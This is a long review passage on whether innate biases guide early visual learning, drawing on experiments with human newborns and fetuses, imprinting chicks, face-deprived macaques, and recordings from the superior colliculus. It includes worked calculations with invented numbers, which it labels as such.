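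Newborns' preference for faces is small for something that might guide learning. They followed a face 1.2 times as far as a scrambled one, and in the video experiment they looked at the face about 1.3 times as long as at the pendulum. The hypothetical detector in the earlier calculation favoured faces by eight to one. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because researchers choose alternatives that newborns find interesting, and the preference would presumably be stronger if the alternative were a blank wall.

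Boys showed almost no preference for the face, yet they learn to recognise faces. If this task measures the bias that guides their learning, a very weak bias seems to be enough. But the task may not be a good measure, since each infant completed only one trial and the alternative was a moving object.

### Preferences before birth

An experiment on fetuses could rule out learning from faces after birth. According to Scientific American, Reid and his team shone three bright dots through the uterine walls of 39 women in their third trimester. The dots formed a face-like triangle or the same triangle upside down. The researchers moved each pattern across the woman's abdomen five times while watching the fetus by ultrasound. Fetuses were more than twice as likely to turn their heads towards the face-like pattern.

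Whether this shows an innate face preference is disputed. Body tissue scatters light, so three separate dots outside the abdomen may reach the fetus as a blur. Discover's *Visual Face-preference in the Human Fetus?* also reports the team's caution that visual experience before birth might produce the preference, though it is hard to think what a fetus could see that resembles two eyes and a mouth.

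Later experiments give the finding some support. In *At First Sight*, Ronga, Poles and colleagues (2025) measured movements of the lens of the eye instead of head turns, and found more of these movements in response to face-like patterns throughout the third trimester. They also describe an experiment by Reissland's group in which fetuses turned more often towards face-like patterns, whether or not the patterns were top-heavy. This would count against the top-heavy account, but the experiment included only nine fetuses. In Ronga's experiment, fetuses with a larger thalamus showed a stronger preference early in the third trimester. The thalamus might be involved, or more mature fetuses might just have both a larger thalamus and a stronger preference.

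### Voices and moving bodies

Fetuses hear much more than they see, which makes newborns' preferences for sounds harder to interpret. Newborns will change how they suck in order to hear their mother's voice. In *Multiple pathways to developmental continuity in infant cognition*, Aslin, Fox and colleagues treat this as evidence of learning before birth. Experience in the womb could also explain a preference for the mother's language.

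It cannot so easily explain the finding by Athena Vouloumanos and colleagues that newborns preferred speech to artificial sounds but listened to monkey calls as readily as to speech. By three months, infants preferred speech to monkey calls. The pattern for faces is similar. Simion and Di Giorgio report that newborns show no preference for a human face over a monkey's when the two are matched for contrast and detail, but three-month-olds prefer the human face. In both cases the early bias seems broad, and experience probably narrows it.

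Prenatal experience is even less likely to explain preferences about movement. Simion and other colleagues showed two-day-olds moving dots that marked the joints of a walking hen. The babies looked longer at these than at randomly moving dots or at the same hen upside down. They had presumably never seen a hen, but they had seen people move. They might also have been responding to something simpler than an animal, such as the way legs swing under gravity.

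Reynolds's account of language gives infants an innate bias of this kind, towards speech addressed to them. He argues that the bias affects both what infants learn from and how their own sounds come to resemble other people's, so they would need no separate system for imitation. He points to blind people who learn to navigate by clicking and listening to the echoes as evidence that a complex skill need not have its own evolved machinery.

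The analogy shows that general learning can produce surprising abilities. But echolocators usually have to train, whereas nearly every child learns a language, and the proposed bias would have to account for this difference. Aslin and Saffran (2025) agree that infants need some constraints to learn efficiently from patterns in what they see and hear, but say these may come from earlier learning as well as from evolution. Newborns' interest in speech could come from either source, because they have already been listening for weeks in the womb.

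### Which part of the brain moves the eyes

If the cortex cannot yet move a newborn's eyes, these preferences must act through the brainstem. Blumberg and Adolph argue that it cannot, because the links from the primary visual cortex to neighbouring visual areas do not seem to develop until after four months, and the pathways between the parietal and frontal areas that control eye movements are not evident until at least three months. They also answer an older argument that newborns must use the cortex because they can distinguish lines at different angles. Researchers have since found neurons in the superior colliculus, and even in the retina, that respond to particular angles.

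Aslin and colleagues object that none of this directly shows that the cortex is disconnected from eye movements in human infants. They add that the main pathways from the motor cortex and to the visual cortex are among the first in the brain to get their insulating sheath, and that newborns' brain activity matches their looking preferences. Blumberg and Adolph reply that the cortex could be receiving signals about what the infant sees without controlling where it looks. In young rats, neurons in the motor cortex fire after a movement rather than before it.

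Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023) raise another objection in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, arguing that subcortical control of a newborn's eyes would not show that the newborn lacks abstract thought, because adult thought relies on loops between the cortex and subcortical structures. They expect the cortex's influence to grow gradually.

Blumberg and Adolph's evidence is stronger for the limbs than for the eyes. In their reply, they say the motor cortex begins to produce movement at a similar stage of development in rats, cats and macaques, so it is unlikely to do so in humans before six months. But they concede that they found no experiments in any species that stimulated the cortex to test its control of eye movements. The evidence about human limbs is not entirely clear either. In their original article, they say magnetic stimulation of the newborn motor cortex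 elicits movements, but in their reply they say it activates the arm muscles without producing movement.

Researchers also disagree about timing. According to Morton and Johnson, the cortex takes over face preferences at about two months, but Blumberg and Adolph think cortical control of the eyes emerges between three and six months. If Blumberg and Adolph are right, either something subcortical produces the two-month-old's new preference, or the cortex can influence looking time before it can direct the eyes. A gradual increase in cortical influence, as Liu and colleagues propose, would fit the face experiments more easily.

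Some behavioural evidence supports a subcortical source. Newborns prefer face-like patterns when they appear in the outer half of an eye's visual field, but not when they appear in the half nearer the nose, and the direct route from the eye to the colliculus is thought to favour the outer half. But this evidence is indirect, because an immature cortical route might have a similar bias.

### The dispute over newborn imitation

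Reports that newborns copy facial gestures show how easily researchers can misread behaviour at this age. Some laboratories have found that newborns stick out their tongues after an adult does, and others have not. Blumberg and Adolph point out that newborns stick out their tongues a lot anyway, most often at birth and less over the next three months. An adult who sticks out a tongue at a newborn will therefore often seem to be imitated, just by chance. A good experiment has to show that babies stick out their tongues more after seeing an adult do it than after seeing something equally exciting.

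The doubts about newborn imitation also affect research on faces. Morton and Johnson used imitation as one of their arguments that newborns' preference for faces is unlearned, and Slater cites it as evidence that newborns have a detailed representation of faces. Neither conclusion depends entirely on imitation, but imitation no longer adds much support to either.

Blumberg and Adolph describe a similar problem with an experiment in which researchers placed newborns on small skateboards. Babies of French mothers moved more when they heard French than when they heard English, and the researchers inferred that newborns have cortical networks ready to recognise their native language. However, the researchers did not find that babies of English-speaking mothers moved more when they heard English than when they heard French.

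The face preference is better supported because several laboratories have found it, although Turati and colleagues mention a failed replication by Easterbrook's group. The experiments still have some of the same weaknesses. Turati and colleagues excluded 27 of their 73 infants, mostly for fussing or drowsiness, and Khan and colleagues could not use the data from 70 of their 200. The results therefore describe newborns who were calm and alert enough to finish, and who may not be typical.

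Even a reliable preference would not show that later learning depends on it. To test that, researchers would need to alter the preference, or what the infant sees because of it, and then measure what the infant learns, but they cannot ethically deprive a newborn of faces. They could compare the later development of infants with naturally weak and strong preferences, but an association might only mean that some infants' brains mature faster. Bosseler (2024) used this kind of design for language, testing whether five-month-olds' brain responses to face-to-face speech predicted their later language growth. Infants that age have had months of conversation, so these responses may be as much a result of learning as a cause of it.

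## Chicks and monkeys raised under controlled conditions

In controlled rearing, researchers determine what an animal experiences from birth or hatching. They have used this method to keep young monkeys and birds from seeing faces. Domestic chicks suit it because they see well and can walk within hours of hatching. A researcher can hatch a chick in darkness and choose the first thing it sees. Monkeys are much closer to humans, but they need months of hand-rearing, so experiments on them have been few and small.

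### Two processes in imprinting

A chick becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees soon after hatching and then tries to stay near it. Biologists call this rapid learning filial imprinting. Johnson and colleagues write that in the laboratory, chicks will imprint on almost any moving object bigger than a matchbox. After a few hours with a red box or a blue ball, a chick prefers it to anything new. In the wild, however, chicks reliably become attached to their mother, even though other things around them also move.

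Gabriel Horn, Brian McCabe, Mark Johnson and others found part of the explanation while looking for where a chick stores what it learns. They traced the learning to the IMM, a small region in the pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. Damaging the IMM before or after a chick saw an object severely impaired the chick's preference for that object. The chick could still perform other visual and learning tasks, and similar damage elsewhere in the forebrain did not significantly impair the preference.

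But the effect depended on the object. Chicks that had imprinted on a rotating red box lost most of their preference, while chicks that had imprinted on a stuffed hen lost only a little. A drug that depletes noradrenaline in the forebrain had the same uneven effect. Chicks with more testosterone also had a stronger preference for the hen, but not for the box. Chicks seemed to have some reason to approach a hen even without having learned about her.

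Johnson and Horn tested this by giving dark-reared chicks a choice between a stuffed hen and objects made from a hen's pelt that had been cut up and rearranged. The head and neck attracted the chicks, as long as the features were arranged correctly. The heads of other bird species attracted them equally well. Damage to the IMM did not remove this preference.

Horn and Johnson concluded that two systems control whom a chick follows. One is a predisposition, an unlearned preference for anything with roughly the head and neck of a bird. The other learns about whatever the chick attends to. In a farmyard, the predisposition is specific enough to pick out the mother, and the learning system then stores what she looks like in particular. Morton and Johnson modelled CONSPEC and CONLERN on these two systems. As with infants, we need only assume that the predisposition selects what the chick sees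 to explain the evidence.

The evidence for a separate learning system is stronger than the evidence for where the predisposition is located. Johnson and colleagues say the optic tectum is likely to be critical for the predisposition, but the lesions they describe all impair learning and spare the predisposition. The separation would be much more convincing if damage to the tectum abolished the preference for hens but left chicks able to imprint on a box. That result would be hard to get, because birds also use the tectum for much of their ordinary vision.

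Imprinting also has a sensitive period. Chicks form attachments most readily in their first days, and once attached to one object they tend to avoid unfamiliar ones, so the learning itself helps to close the period. Early guidance therefore matters more for chicks than for a learner that could correct its mistakes later, because a chick that spends its first days attached to the wrong object may not get another chance to attach to the right one.

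The predisposition still affects the chick's preferences after it has learned. In *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain* (2024), chicks that had imprinted on one shade of red sometimes preferred a different red they had never seen. They probably had an unlearned preference for some colours, which combined with what they had learned. Curiosity about new things would not explain the result, because only certain new colours attracted them.

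### Many weak preferences

Giorgio Vallortigara and his colleagues have spent decades testing what visually naive chicks prefer. In *Face detection mechanisms*, he and Kobylkov report that newly hatched chicks approach face-like patterns but have no general preference for top-heavy ones. A preference for top-heavy patterns is the main rival explanation of why human newborns prefer faces. Seeing a live chick for the first time activates part of a chick's amygdala, a structure involved in emotion and social behaviour, and the group has recorded face-selective neurons in chicks that had never seen a face. Newly hatched tortoises also prefer face-like patterns, although they are solitary and have no mother to follow, so the preference may have evolved for noticing animals in general rather than for finding a parent.

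Chicks have several other unlearned preferences, most of them weak and short-lived. This is puzzling if the preferences serve to help chicks find their mother, since stronger ones should help them find her faster. Versace and de Bivort (2026), in *Multiple weak biases support adaptive choices without prior experience*, propose that a chick with a strong preference for red would run to every red object, whereas one with weak preferences for several features would commit itself only when they occurred together. In their mathematical model, evolution favours preferences for features that are common in the target and rare in the background. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (2026) gives the example of a reddish colour, upward movement and changes of speed, which together indicate a hen much better than any one alone.

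A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much combining the features helps. Suppose that one in every hundred things a chick might approach is its mother, that each of the three features is visible in 80% of sightings of her and in 5% of sightings of other things, and that the features occur independently. A chick that approached anything red would be right about 14% of the time. Requiring two features would raise this to 72%, and requiring all three would raise it to 98%. However, all three would be visible in only about half of the chick's sightings of its mother, so it would sometimes hesitate when it should approach her.

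The calculation depends heavily on the features being independent, but features that occur together in a hen may also occur together in other animals. A fox, for example, is reddish, changes speed and has a face. Foxes are presumably much rarer than hens in a chick's first days, however, and the model fits the available evidence about weak preferences. It may also explain why human newborns look at faces only slightly more than at other things, since experiments usually present an image without the voice, smell and warmth that normally accompany a face. Versace and de Bivort's predictions still need direct tests, ideally with chicks that encounter the features separately and together among many distracting objects.

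### Waiting for a hidden object

A chick that has imprinted on an object will go where it thinks the object is, so researchers can use imprinting to test what chicks expect. Vallortigara's group did this in 1998 to study object permanence, the expectation that an object still exists when it is out of sight. They trained five-day-old chicks to look behind a screen for the object they had imprinted on, and the chicks could then find it when it disappeared behind one of two screens.

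These chicks might have learned about hidden objects in their first few days. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) therefore controlled everything their chicks saw. They hatched the chicks in darkness and used night-vision goggles to carry each one to its own chamber, with displays covering two opposite walls. They even provided food as a heap of grain in a transparent trough, so that it would not behave like a solid object or hide one.

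In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a single red virtual object that moved around an empty virtual room and was never hidden. During the next six days, a chick could start a test by walking up to the object. Two screens rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one and stayed there for two minutes. In a harder version, a screen slid to the middle of the room, covered the object and returned to its place with the object still hidden behind it. In both versions, the chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the object.

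The second experiment tested whether chicks could learn that object permanence is false. Eight chicks saw the object go behind one of two screens thousands of times. When the screens came down, four of the chicks always saw the object where it had gone, while the other four always saw it behind the opposite screen, as if it had teleported. Both patterns were equally predictable. During the tests the screens stayed up, so the chicks couldn't learn from them where the object was. The chicks raised with teleportation still waited by the screen where the object had disappeared.

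| What the chicks had seen | Test | Chicks that preferred the screen hiding the object, or where it vanished | Size of the preference (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | Object moves behind a screen | 8 of 8 | 2.93 |
| No hiding | Screen carries the object away | 7 of 8 | 1.37 |
| Normal hiding | Object moves behind a screen | 4 of 4 | 5.59 |
| Teleporting | Object moves behind a screen | 4 of 4 | 2.48 |

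The figures are for the first minute of the search, and the preference faded in the second. Cohen's d is the average preference divided by how much it varied between chicks, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

The groups are very small, but the chicks completed more than a thousand trials each on average, so there is little doubt about what these particular chicks did. If chicks had chosen a favourite screen at random, all eight in the second experiment would have favoured the place of disappearance only once in 256 experiments. The evidence about whether teleportation had any effect is much weaker. Wood and colleagues describe the two groups' behaviour as nearly identical, but with four chicks in each, they could easily have missed a moderate weakening of the preference.

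A chick could also behave this way without object permanence, by going to the last place where it saw something it likes. The harder test in the first experiment counts against this explanation, because the chicks last saw the object in the middle of the room and then went to the screen that had carried it away. But they might have followed the screen because it moved. The chicks raised with teleportation never took the harder test, so their results are easier to explain by a habit of waiting where things disappear.

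These chicks also had little reason to learn the unnatural rule. The chamber was only 66 cm long and 42 cm wide, so a chick that waited at the wrong screen was never far from where the object reappeared. An animal may learn where something will be and not bother to go there. Making the chicks walk farther, or giving them only a short time to reach the object, would show whether they could not learn the rule or learned it but did not act on it.

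### Three explanations for the chicks' behaviour

Wood and colleagues' main explanation is an inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to draw some conclusions and not others from the same data. Many neurons follow a rule that strengthens a connection when the cells at its two ends fire in quick succession. This rule favours things that change smoothly, since neighbouring neurons respond one after another as an object moves past. It would also make teleportation hard to learn, because the object reappeared 5 to 25 seconds after it was fully hidden, while this kind of learning usually links events within a fraction of a second. So the rule could explain why the chicks failed to learn where the object reappeared, but not why they waited for a minute at the place where it vanished.

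A second possibility, which Wood and colleagues combine with the first, is that the chicks had already learned something in the egg. Before an animal can see, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does, so a brain that learned from these waves might come to expect continuous movement. This expectation might then have survived four days of contrary evidence because a critical period had ended, leaving part of the brain hard to change. The brain would still have learned from scratch in Byrnes's sense, with innate activity as its training data. However, retinal waves don't pass behind anything and come out again, so it's less clear how a brain could learn from them that hidden things persist than that visible things move smoothly.

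Byrnes has suggested that no learning was involved. He proposes that each point on the optic tectum's map of the visual field might hold an estimate of the probability that something there is worth approaching. Incoming evidence would update the estimates, and visible motion would shift them across the map. When an object vanished, the last estimate would remain where it disappeared. Such an algorithm could have evolved because objects in nature do not teleport, and seeing objects teleport, however often, would not change it.

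Byrnes presents this as a hunch, and he could not establish whether the tectum can shift its estimates in this way. The tectum would also need to keep the estimate for a minute while the chick walked and turned its head, and it would need a signal indicating which object the chick wanted, which could come only from the IMM or somewhere similar. But the proposal explains the results from the teleporting world well. Experience should not change a fixed algorithm, while enough of it should overcome a learner's bias, but it is hard to say whether thousands of examples in four days are many or few for a chick.

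Wood and colleagues report that chicks raised with an object that visibly jumps from place to place later do worse at finding hidden objects. Experience can therefore impair the behaviour, but this does not by itself rule out a fixed algorithm. Chicks also need to see smooth movement to learn to recognise objects, so those raised with a jumping object may search poorly because they never learned to recognise it. To exclude this, researchers would have to show that such chicks still recognise the object and want to be near it.

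The three explanations predict different results in experiments that nobody seems to have done:

| Experiment | Bias in the learning system | Training before hatching | Fixed tectal algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt retinal waves but leave the eyes working | Chicks still wait where the object vanished | The behaviour weakens or disappears | Chicks still wait where the object vanished |
| Silence the pallium while the object is hidden | The behaviour disappears | The behaviour probably disappears | The behaviour continues |
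| Show far more teleporting, and make mistakes costly | Chicks eventually change screens | Chicks change unless a critical period has ended | Chicks still turn first to where the object vanished |

Silencing the pallium would be the most informative experiment for the wider question, but a chick that loses its memory of the object may also lose interest in finding it. A virtual hen might solve this problem, since chicks approach a hen even without a working IMM. The retinal experiment would also be inconclusive, because the waves might train the tectum as well as the pallium. An easier way to study the learning explanations is to give an artificial network the same visual input as the chicks, as *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) does for a different task.

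### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Chicks might rely on innate circuits more than primates do, so even small experiments on monkeys are important. For *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008), Sugita raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any face. He reported that when they were then shown photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces to other things and could distinguish individual faces of both species. He then exposed each monkey to either human or monkey faces for a month. Afterwards, it could distinguish faces of the species it had seen but had great difficulty distinguishing those of the other.

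Johnson and colleagues took this as support for their theory, because the original preference was for faces of any kind, as one would expect from a crude detector, and experience then narrowed it. The results also suggested that learning about faces could be delayed for two years and still succeed, which would be a very long sensitive period.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues obtained different results in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017). They raised three macaques from birth, wearing welders' masks so that the monkeys would not see their faces. The monkeys had toys, furry surrogate mothers and daily play with people, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. Four control monkeys lived with other monkeys and saw faces normally. The researchers then scanned the monkeys in both groups as they looked at pictures.

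By 200 days of age, the control monkeys all had face patches, areas of the temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to other objects. The face-deprived monkeys showed only a weak and inconsistent preference for faces in these areas, or none. Yet they had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in about the usual places, so their visual cortex had not failed to develop in general. Their hand patches were on average larger than the controls'. The region where face patches normally form still responded to faces, but less than to hands or objects.

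The monkeys' eye movements differed in the same way. When a picture contained both faces and hands, all four controls looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that looking at faces is not innate. They argued that a normal infant monkey learns to look at faces because it gets useful information from them, and that the deprived monkeys had learned to look at hands for the same reason.

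Part of the conflict with Sugita is about his statistics. Arcaro and colleagues point out that the face-deprived monkeys in his study looked at faces more than objects on average, but that the difference was statistically significant only in his control monkeys. The same was true of their ability to distinguish faces. His study is therefore weak evidence for an innate preference, but it is not evidence that the preference was absent, since results from small groups of monkeys often fall short of significance.

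The two experiments also made somewhat different comparisons. Sugita compared faces with objects, while the main analysis by Arcaro and colleagues compared faces with hands, which the deprived monkeys had seen all their lives during feeding and play. The two sets of results could both be right if monkeys have a slight innate preference for faces and a much greater learned interest in hands.

The age at testing may matter even more. Arcaro and colleagues did not show the deprived monkeys a face until they were at least 90 days old, to preserve the deprivation. In human infants, the early tendency to follow faces declines within about six weeks, and monkeys mature faster. If monkeys have a similar mechanism, it could have disappeared before the first test. *Face processing in animal models* (2024) describes an experiment on rhesus macaques raised without faces and tested at three weeks, the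 right age to look for such a mechanism. Its results support a coarse early representation of faces, which makes it harder to accept that macaques have to learn all their interest in faces.

### Can a map and viewing habits replace a face detector?

Arcaro and Livingstone have a theory of how face patches could form without innate knowledge of faces. Their theory starts from retinotopic maps, in which neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring points in the brain. Newborn macaques have such maps throughout their visual cortex, including the areas that later acquire face patches. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) argue in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* that these maps are the cortex's main innate organisation, and that experience produces most of the rest.

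In a map of this kind, neurons for the centre of the visual field cover small areas, while those for the edges cover large ones. Many visual neurons respond more to a line that ends within their area than to one that continues beyond it. In the centre, this favours short and therefore curved contours, which are abundant in faces. At the edges, it favours long, straight contours, which are more common in buildings and landscapes.

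Monkeys look directly at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the part of the map that represents the centre of the visual field, where neurons already respond fairly well to round shapes. Repeated activity strengthens the connections that respond to faces, and competition between inputs causes similar neurons to cluster. A face patch therefore forms in the same part of the brain in nearly every monkey. Scenes fill the whole visual field, so scene patches form in the part of the map that represents its edges.

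This theory explains how the brain can develop regions for things evolution could not have prepared it for, such as written symbols. Young monkeys that learned to distinguish symbols developed patches for them in consistent places. People who can read have a region for text, and people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have one for its characters. If general learning can produce these regions, it can presumably produce a face region too. The theory also fits a finding in *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues, 2017) that selective responses to faces emerged gradually in normally raised monkeys.

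But the theory works only if the monkey looks at faces, and the map does not cause it to. Livingstone, Arcaro and Schade conceded this in *Cortex Is Cortex*, a 2018 reply to researchers who think that connections with socially responsive areas predispose face patches to process faces. They suggested that a newborn's early interest in faces might come from the superior colliculus, which responds more strongly to the upper half of the visual field. They supported Johnson's theory but rejected the idea that newborns have a template of a face.

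That concession brings the two sides much closer than the 2017 paper suggests. Both now allow that something subcortical may bias what a newborn primate looks at, and that the cortex learns from the result. They still disagree about how specific the bias is to faces. The proposal that maps and viewing habits are sufficient is therefore a theory of how the cortex organises what the animal sees, and it is compatible with innate guidance of what the animal looks at. Even the maps may need innate activity, because retinal waves refine them before birth.

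### The reply from Kobylkov and Vallortigara

Kobylkov and Vallortigara accept that monkeys need to see faces to develop face patches, but deny that this counts against an innate face detector. The detector could be subcortical, in which case a missing patch in the cortex is irrelevant. Or a newborn's cortex could contain face-selective neurons too sparse for a brain scan to detect. The second possibility is realistic, since Arcaro and Livingstone themselves mention that other researchers have found such neurons in macaques less than six weeks old.

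Kobylkov and Vallortigara also argue that the control monkeys' behaviour supports their view. These monkeys looked at faces months before they had face patches, so something other than a patch must have directed their eyes. Kobylkov and Vallortigara think this was an innate detector that later guides the development of the cortex, but the observation also fits Arcaro and colleagues' explanation that the monkeys learned to look at faces.

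Their remaining objection is that if a young brain expects to see faces at a certain age, a year without them might damage a system that was present at birth. Arcaro and colleagues anticipated this and called such a predisposition weak and hard to distinguish from learning. That seems too quick, because an innate ability can be lost without use. If a kitten's eye stays closed for its first months, that eye loses most of its influence over the visual cortex, although its connections were working at birth.

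However, normal newborn monkeys show no sign of a face patch that deprivation could destroy, so the evidence is fairly good that the patches are a product of experience. The evidence is much weaker on whether infants have an innate tendency to look at faces, because deprivation might have abolished that tendency before anyone tested for it. Arcaro and Livingstone report that the deprived monkeys' face-selective regions never became as strong as normal, even after the monkeys began to see faces. The monkeys nevertheless joined groups of other young monkeys without obvious difficulty.

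Kobylkov and Vallortigara also ask why the centre of the visual field should favour the curves found in faces, unless it evolved to see such things. This argument is less convincing, because Arcaro and Livingstone derive the preference from the size of the areas that neurons cover, and fine central vision has so many uses that it needs no special connection with faces.

### What rearing experiments can show about necessity

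Raising monkeys without faces tests whether the cortex needs exposure to faces, but not whether it needs innate guidance, because the deprived monkeys still had a working brainstem, with all its orienting reflexes and rewards. Their hand patches may have depended on those reflexes and rewards. Hands move, bring food and touch the animal, and a monkey without any innate interest in movement, food or touch might not have learned that hands were important. To show that guidance is unnecessary, an experimenter would have to let monkeys see faces but remove their tendency to attend to them.

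Chicks come closer to providing such a test. A chick that sees only a red box becomes attached to it, so the IMM can learn about an object that the predisposition for hens did not help select. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim that learning needs innate signals, at least for this predisposition and this kind of learning. The chick still learns, but about an object that is useless to it, so its innate preference for hens seems to affect mainly what it learns, rather than whether it can learn.

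But a chick with a red box still turns towards movement and finds it rewarding to be near the object. Nobody has shown that the IMM would learn anything useful without this more general guidance. Recognising a box is also much simpler than planning or using language, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a brain could develop those abilities without innate guidance.

### From birds to mammals

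Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor roughly 300 million years ago, and a bird's pallium lacks the layered structure of a mammal's cortex. The tectum is also more important in birds. It receives most of the output of a chick's eyes, whereas the colliculus receives only a small part of the output of a primate's. An algorithm that runs in a chick's tectum might have moved to the cortex in primates or disappeared.

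Chicks and human infants also face different problems. A chick has to find and follow its mother on its first day, so evolution probably favored preferences that work at once. A human infant cannot follow anyone, and its parents carry it for months. Wood and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether their result applies to animals that mature more slowly and learn more flexibly. Generalizing from chicks would probably overestimate how much a human newborn knows.

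The animal experiments are more useful for showing what is possible. If a chick's small brain can recognise the arrangement of a head without having seen one, it is hard to argue that such a detector is too complicated for a genome to specify. Human newborns, chicks and tortoises may have inherited their preference for face-like patterns from a common ancestor, in which case an old structure such as the tectum would be a natural place to look for the detector. They may also have evolved the preference separately, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara warn that the detectors could differ, since chicks see much more sharply than newborn primates. Even comparisons among primates need care, because rhesus macaques are poor at telling one another's faces apart.

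## Recordings that locate the early face signal

Newborn humans and newly hatched chicks turn towards face-like patterns. Researchers usually attribute this to a detector in the superior colliculus or, in birds, the optic tectum. Recordings can test that location better than behaviour, which can't confirm it, but researchers can put electrodes only into animals and have to study human infants and fetuses with coarser methods. Even when a recording finds a face signal in a structure, that structure may have received the signal from elsewhere or learned to produce it.

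### How the colliculus moves the eyes

The colliculus's map of the visual field is in its upper layers, directly above its map of movements. Neurons that respond to a light 8 degrees to the left are above neurons that fire just before the eyes jump 8 degrees to the left, so the colliculus can turn a location into a movement without much calculation. Other brainstem circuits convert this activity into commands for the eye muscles.

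An animal usually has several things it could look at, and physiologists often describe the choice between them as accumulation to a threshold. Activity builds up at several sites on the movement map, and the sites inhibit one another. When activity at one site reaches the threshold, the neurons there fire a burst and the eyes move. Brightness, movement or an expected reward can strengthen the input to a site, which makes that site more likely to reach the threshold first.

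A small difference in activity can affect where the eyes go first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that activity for two objects builds up at independent rates that vary from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of 20% of the average. If one object is a face and its average rate is 10% higher, the eyes will go to the face first about 64% of the time. If its rate is only 3.5% higher, they will go there first 55% of the time, which is about the share of looking time that newborns in Khan's study spent on a face. First looks and looking time are different measures, but the comparison suggests that a very crude detector in the colliculus could account for what newborns do.

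### The proposed route around the visual cortex

In the standard subcortical account, face signals travel from the retina to the colliculus, then to the pulvinar, and then to the amygdala and the higher visual areas of the cortex. This route bypasses the primary visual cortex (V1), where most visual signals first enter the cortex.

This route could help the cortex learn in two ways. The colliculus could turn the eyes towards a face, which would select the cortex's input. The pulvinar could also inform the cortex that a face is present, which would be closer to a teaching signal.

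*Fast Detection of Snakes and Emotional Faces in the Macaque Amygdala* provides some support for the last stage of the route. It compared responses to the same 16 pictures in the amygdala and the pulvinar, recorded in different monkeys. Pictures that excited one structure also tended to excite the other, and responses in the pulvinar accounted for 82% of the variation in the amygdala. We would expect this correlation if the pulvinar relays signals to the amygdala, but both structures also receive signals from the cortex, which could produce the same correlation.

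### Early recordings from monkeys

In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (2014), 216 of 605 neurons responded to the test images. They responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval, and more slowly to photographs of real faces. Blurring the images did not change the responses, as expected of a coarse detector.

In *Population Coding of Facial Information in the Monkey Superior Colliculus and Pulvinar*, Nguyen, Nishimaru and colleagues (2016) analysed the responses of 112 neurons in the colliculus and 68 in the pulvinar to 35 photographs of five people. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, the combined activity in each structure contained rough information about the person's sex, identity and head position. It did not reliably distinguish left profiles from right ones. It also contained no information about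 where the person was looking, even though the monkeys had spent about 11 months learning to judge gaze direction in these photographs.

The evidence so far doesn't show whether the neurons respond to the arrangement of a face or to eyes or mouths wherever they appear. Le, Le and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* by recording from 146 neurons in two adult monkeys. They used simple faces drawn inside four different outlines, and scrambled versions with the same features in random positions. On average, the neurons responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces, and less to the scrambled ones. Reversing light and dark made little difference.

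These neurons are a poor match for newborns' behaviour. Newborns' eyes follow an upright face-like pattern further than some inverted ones, and in the 2005 experiment they preferred upright faces only when the features were darker than their surroundings. *Face detection mechanisms* also argues that it is premature to call responses face-specific if they are the same whether the face is upright or upside down. A preference for symmetry might explain the neurons' responses, since upright and inverted faces are symmetrical and the scrambled ones were presumably less symmetrical.

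The 32 neurons that covered the centre of the visual field did better. Their combined activity in the first 50 milliseconds was enough to sort face-like patterns from others with 72.5% accuracy. In the next 50 milliseconds, accuracy rose to 92.5%, and upright faces became distinguishable from inverted ones. But these neurons respond to what the animal is already looking at. To turn the eyes towards a face, the colliculus needs to detect it off to one side. Over the first 100 milliseconds, the neurons that cover that part of the visual field distinguished drawings with features from blank outlines, but not faces from scrambled faces.

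Some of the reported timings are also doubtful. Le and colleagues include responses that began 10 milliseconds after the image appeared, before signals would normally have left the retina. They counted a response as starting when firing rose two standard deviations above its earlier level, and random changes in firing will sometimes be that large.

### A preference for faces within 50 milliseconds

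The best recordings come from Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*. They showed two macaques 150 images, 30 each of faces, bodies, hands, fruit or vegetables, and human-made objects. The images appeared about 8 degrees from where the monkeys were looking. The researchers matched the five categories for contrast, size and the amount of detail at different scales, so that neurons could not favour faces merely because the face images were bolder. Such controls matter because neurons in the colliculus can respond more strongly to objects of any kind than to visual noise, as *Saccadic “inhibition” unveils the late influence of image content on oculomotor programming* notes.

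The 222 neurons began to respond about 40 milliseconds after an image appeared. At 60 milliseconds, about half of them distinguished between the categories, and nearly all of those preferred faces. A second wave of activity peaked at 110 milliseconds. By then almost 80% distinguished between categories, but roughly equal numbers preferred faces, fruit and human-made objects. Neurons in the temporal cortex usually begin to distinguish faces from other objects only after 80 to 100 milliseconds, so feedback from them cannot explain the first wave, though it may well explain the second.

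Yu and colleagues also trained a computer program to guess from the neurons' activity whether an image contained a face. It did better than chance (50%) at 40 milliseconds, reached 80% accuracy by 60 milliseconds and peaked at 92% at 100 milliseconds. The program was much worse at telling upright faces from inverted ones, with 59% accuracy in the first wave and 67% in the second. It could tell monkey faces from human faces with 69% accuracy in the first wave and 89% in the second.

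An accuracy of 80% is less impressive when faces are rare. Suppose that faces fill 5% of the places an infant could look, as in the earlier example, and that a detector classifies both faces and other things correctly 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 places, it would respond to 40 of the 50 faces and to 190 of the 950 other things, so only about 17% of the infant's fixations would land on faces. This is still more than three times the share expected from looking around at random.

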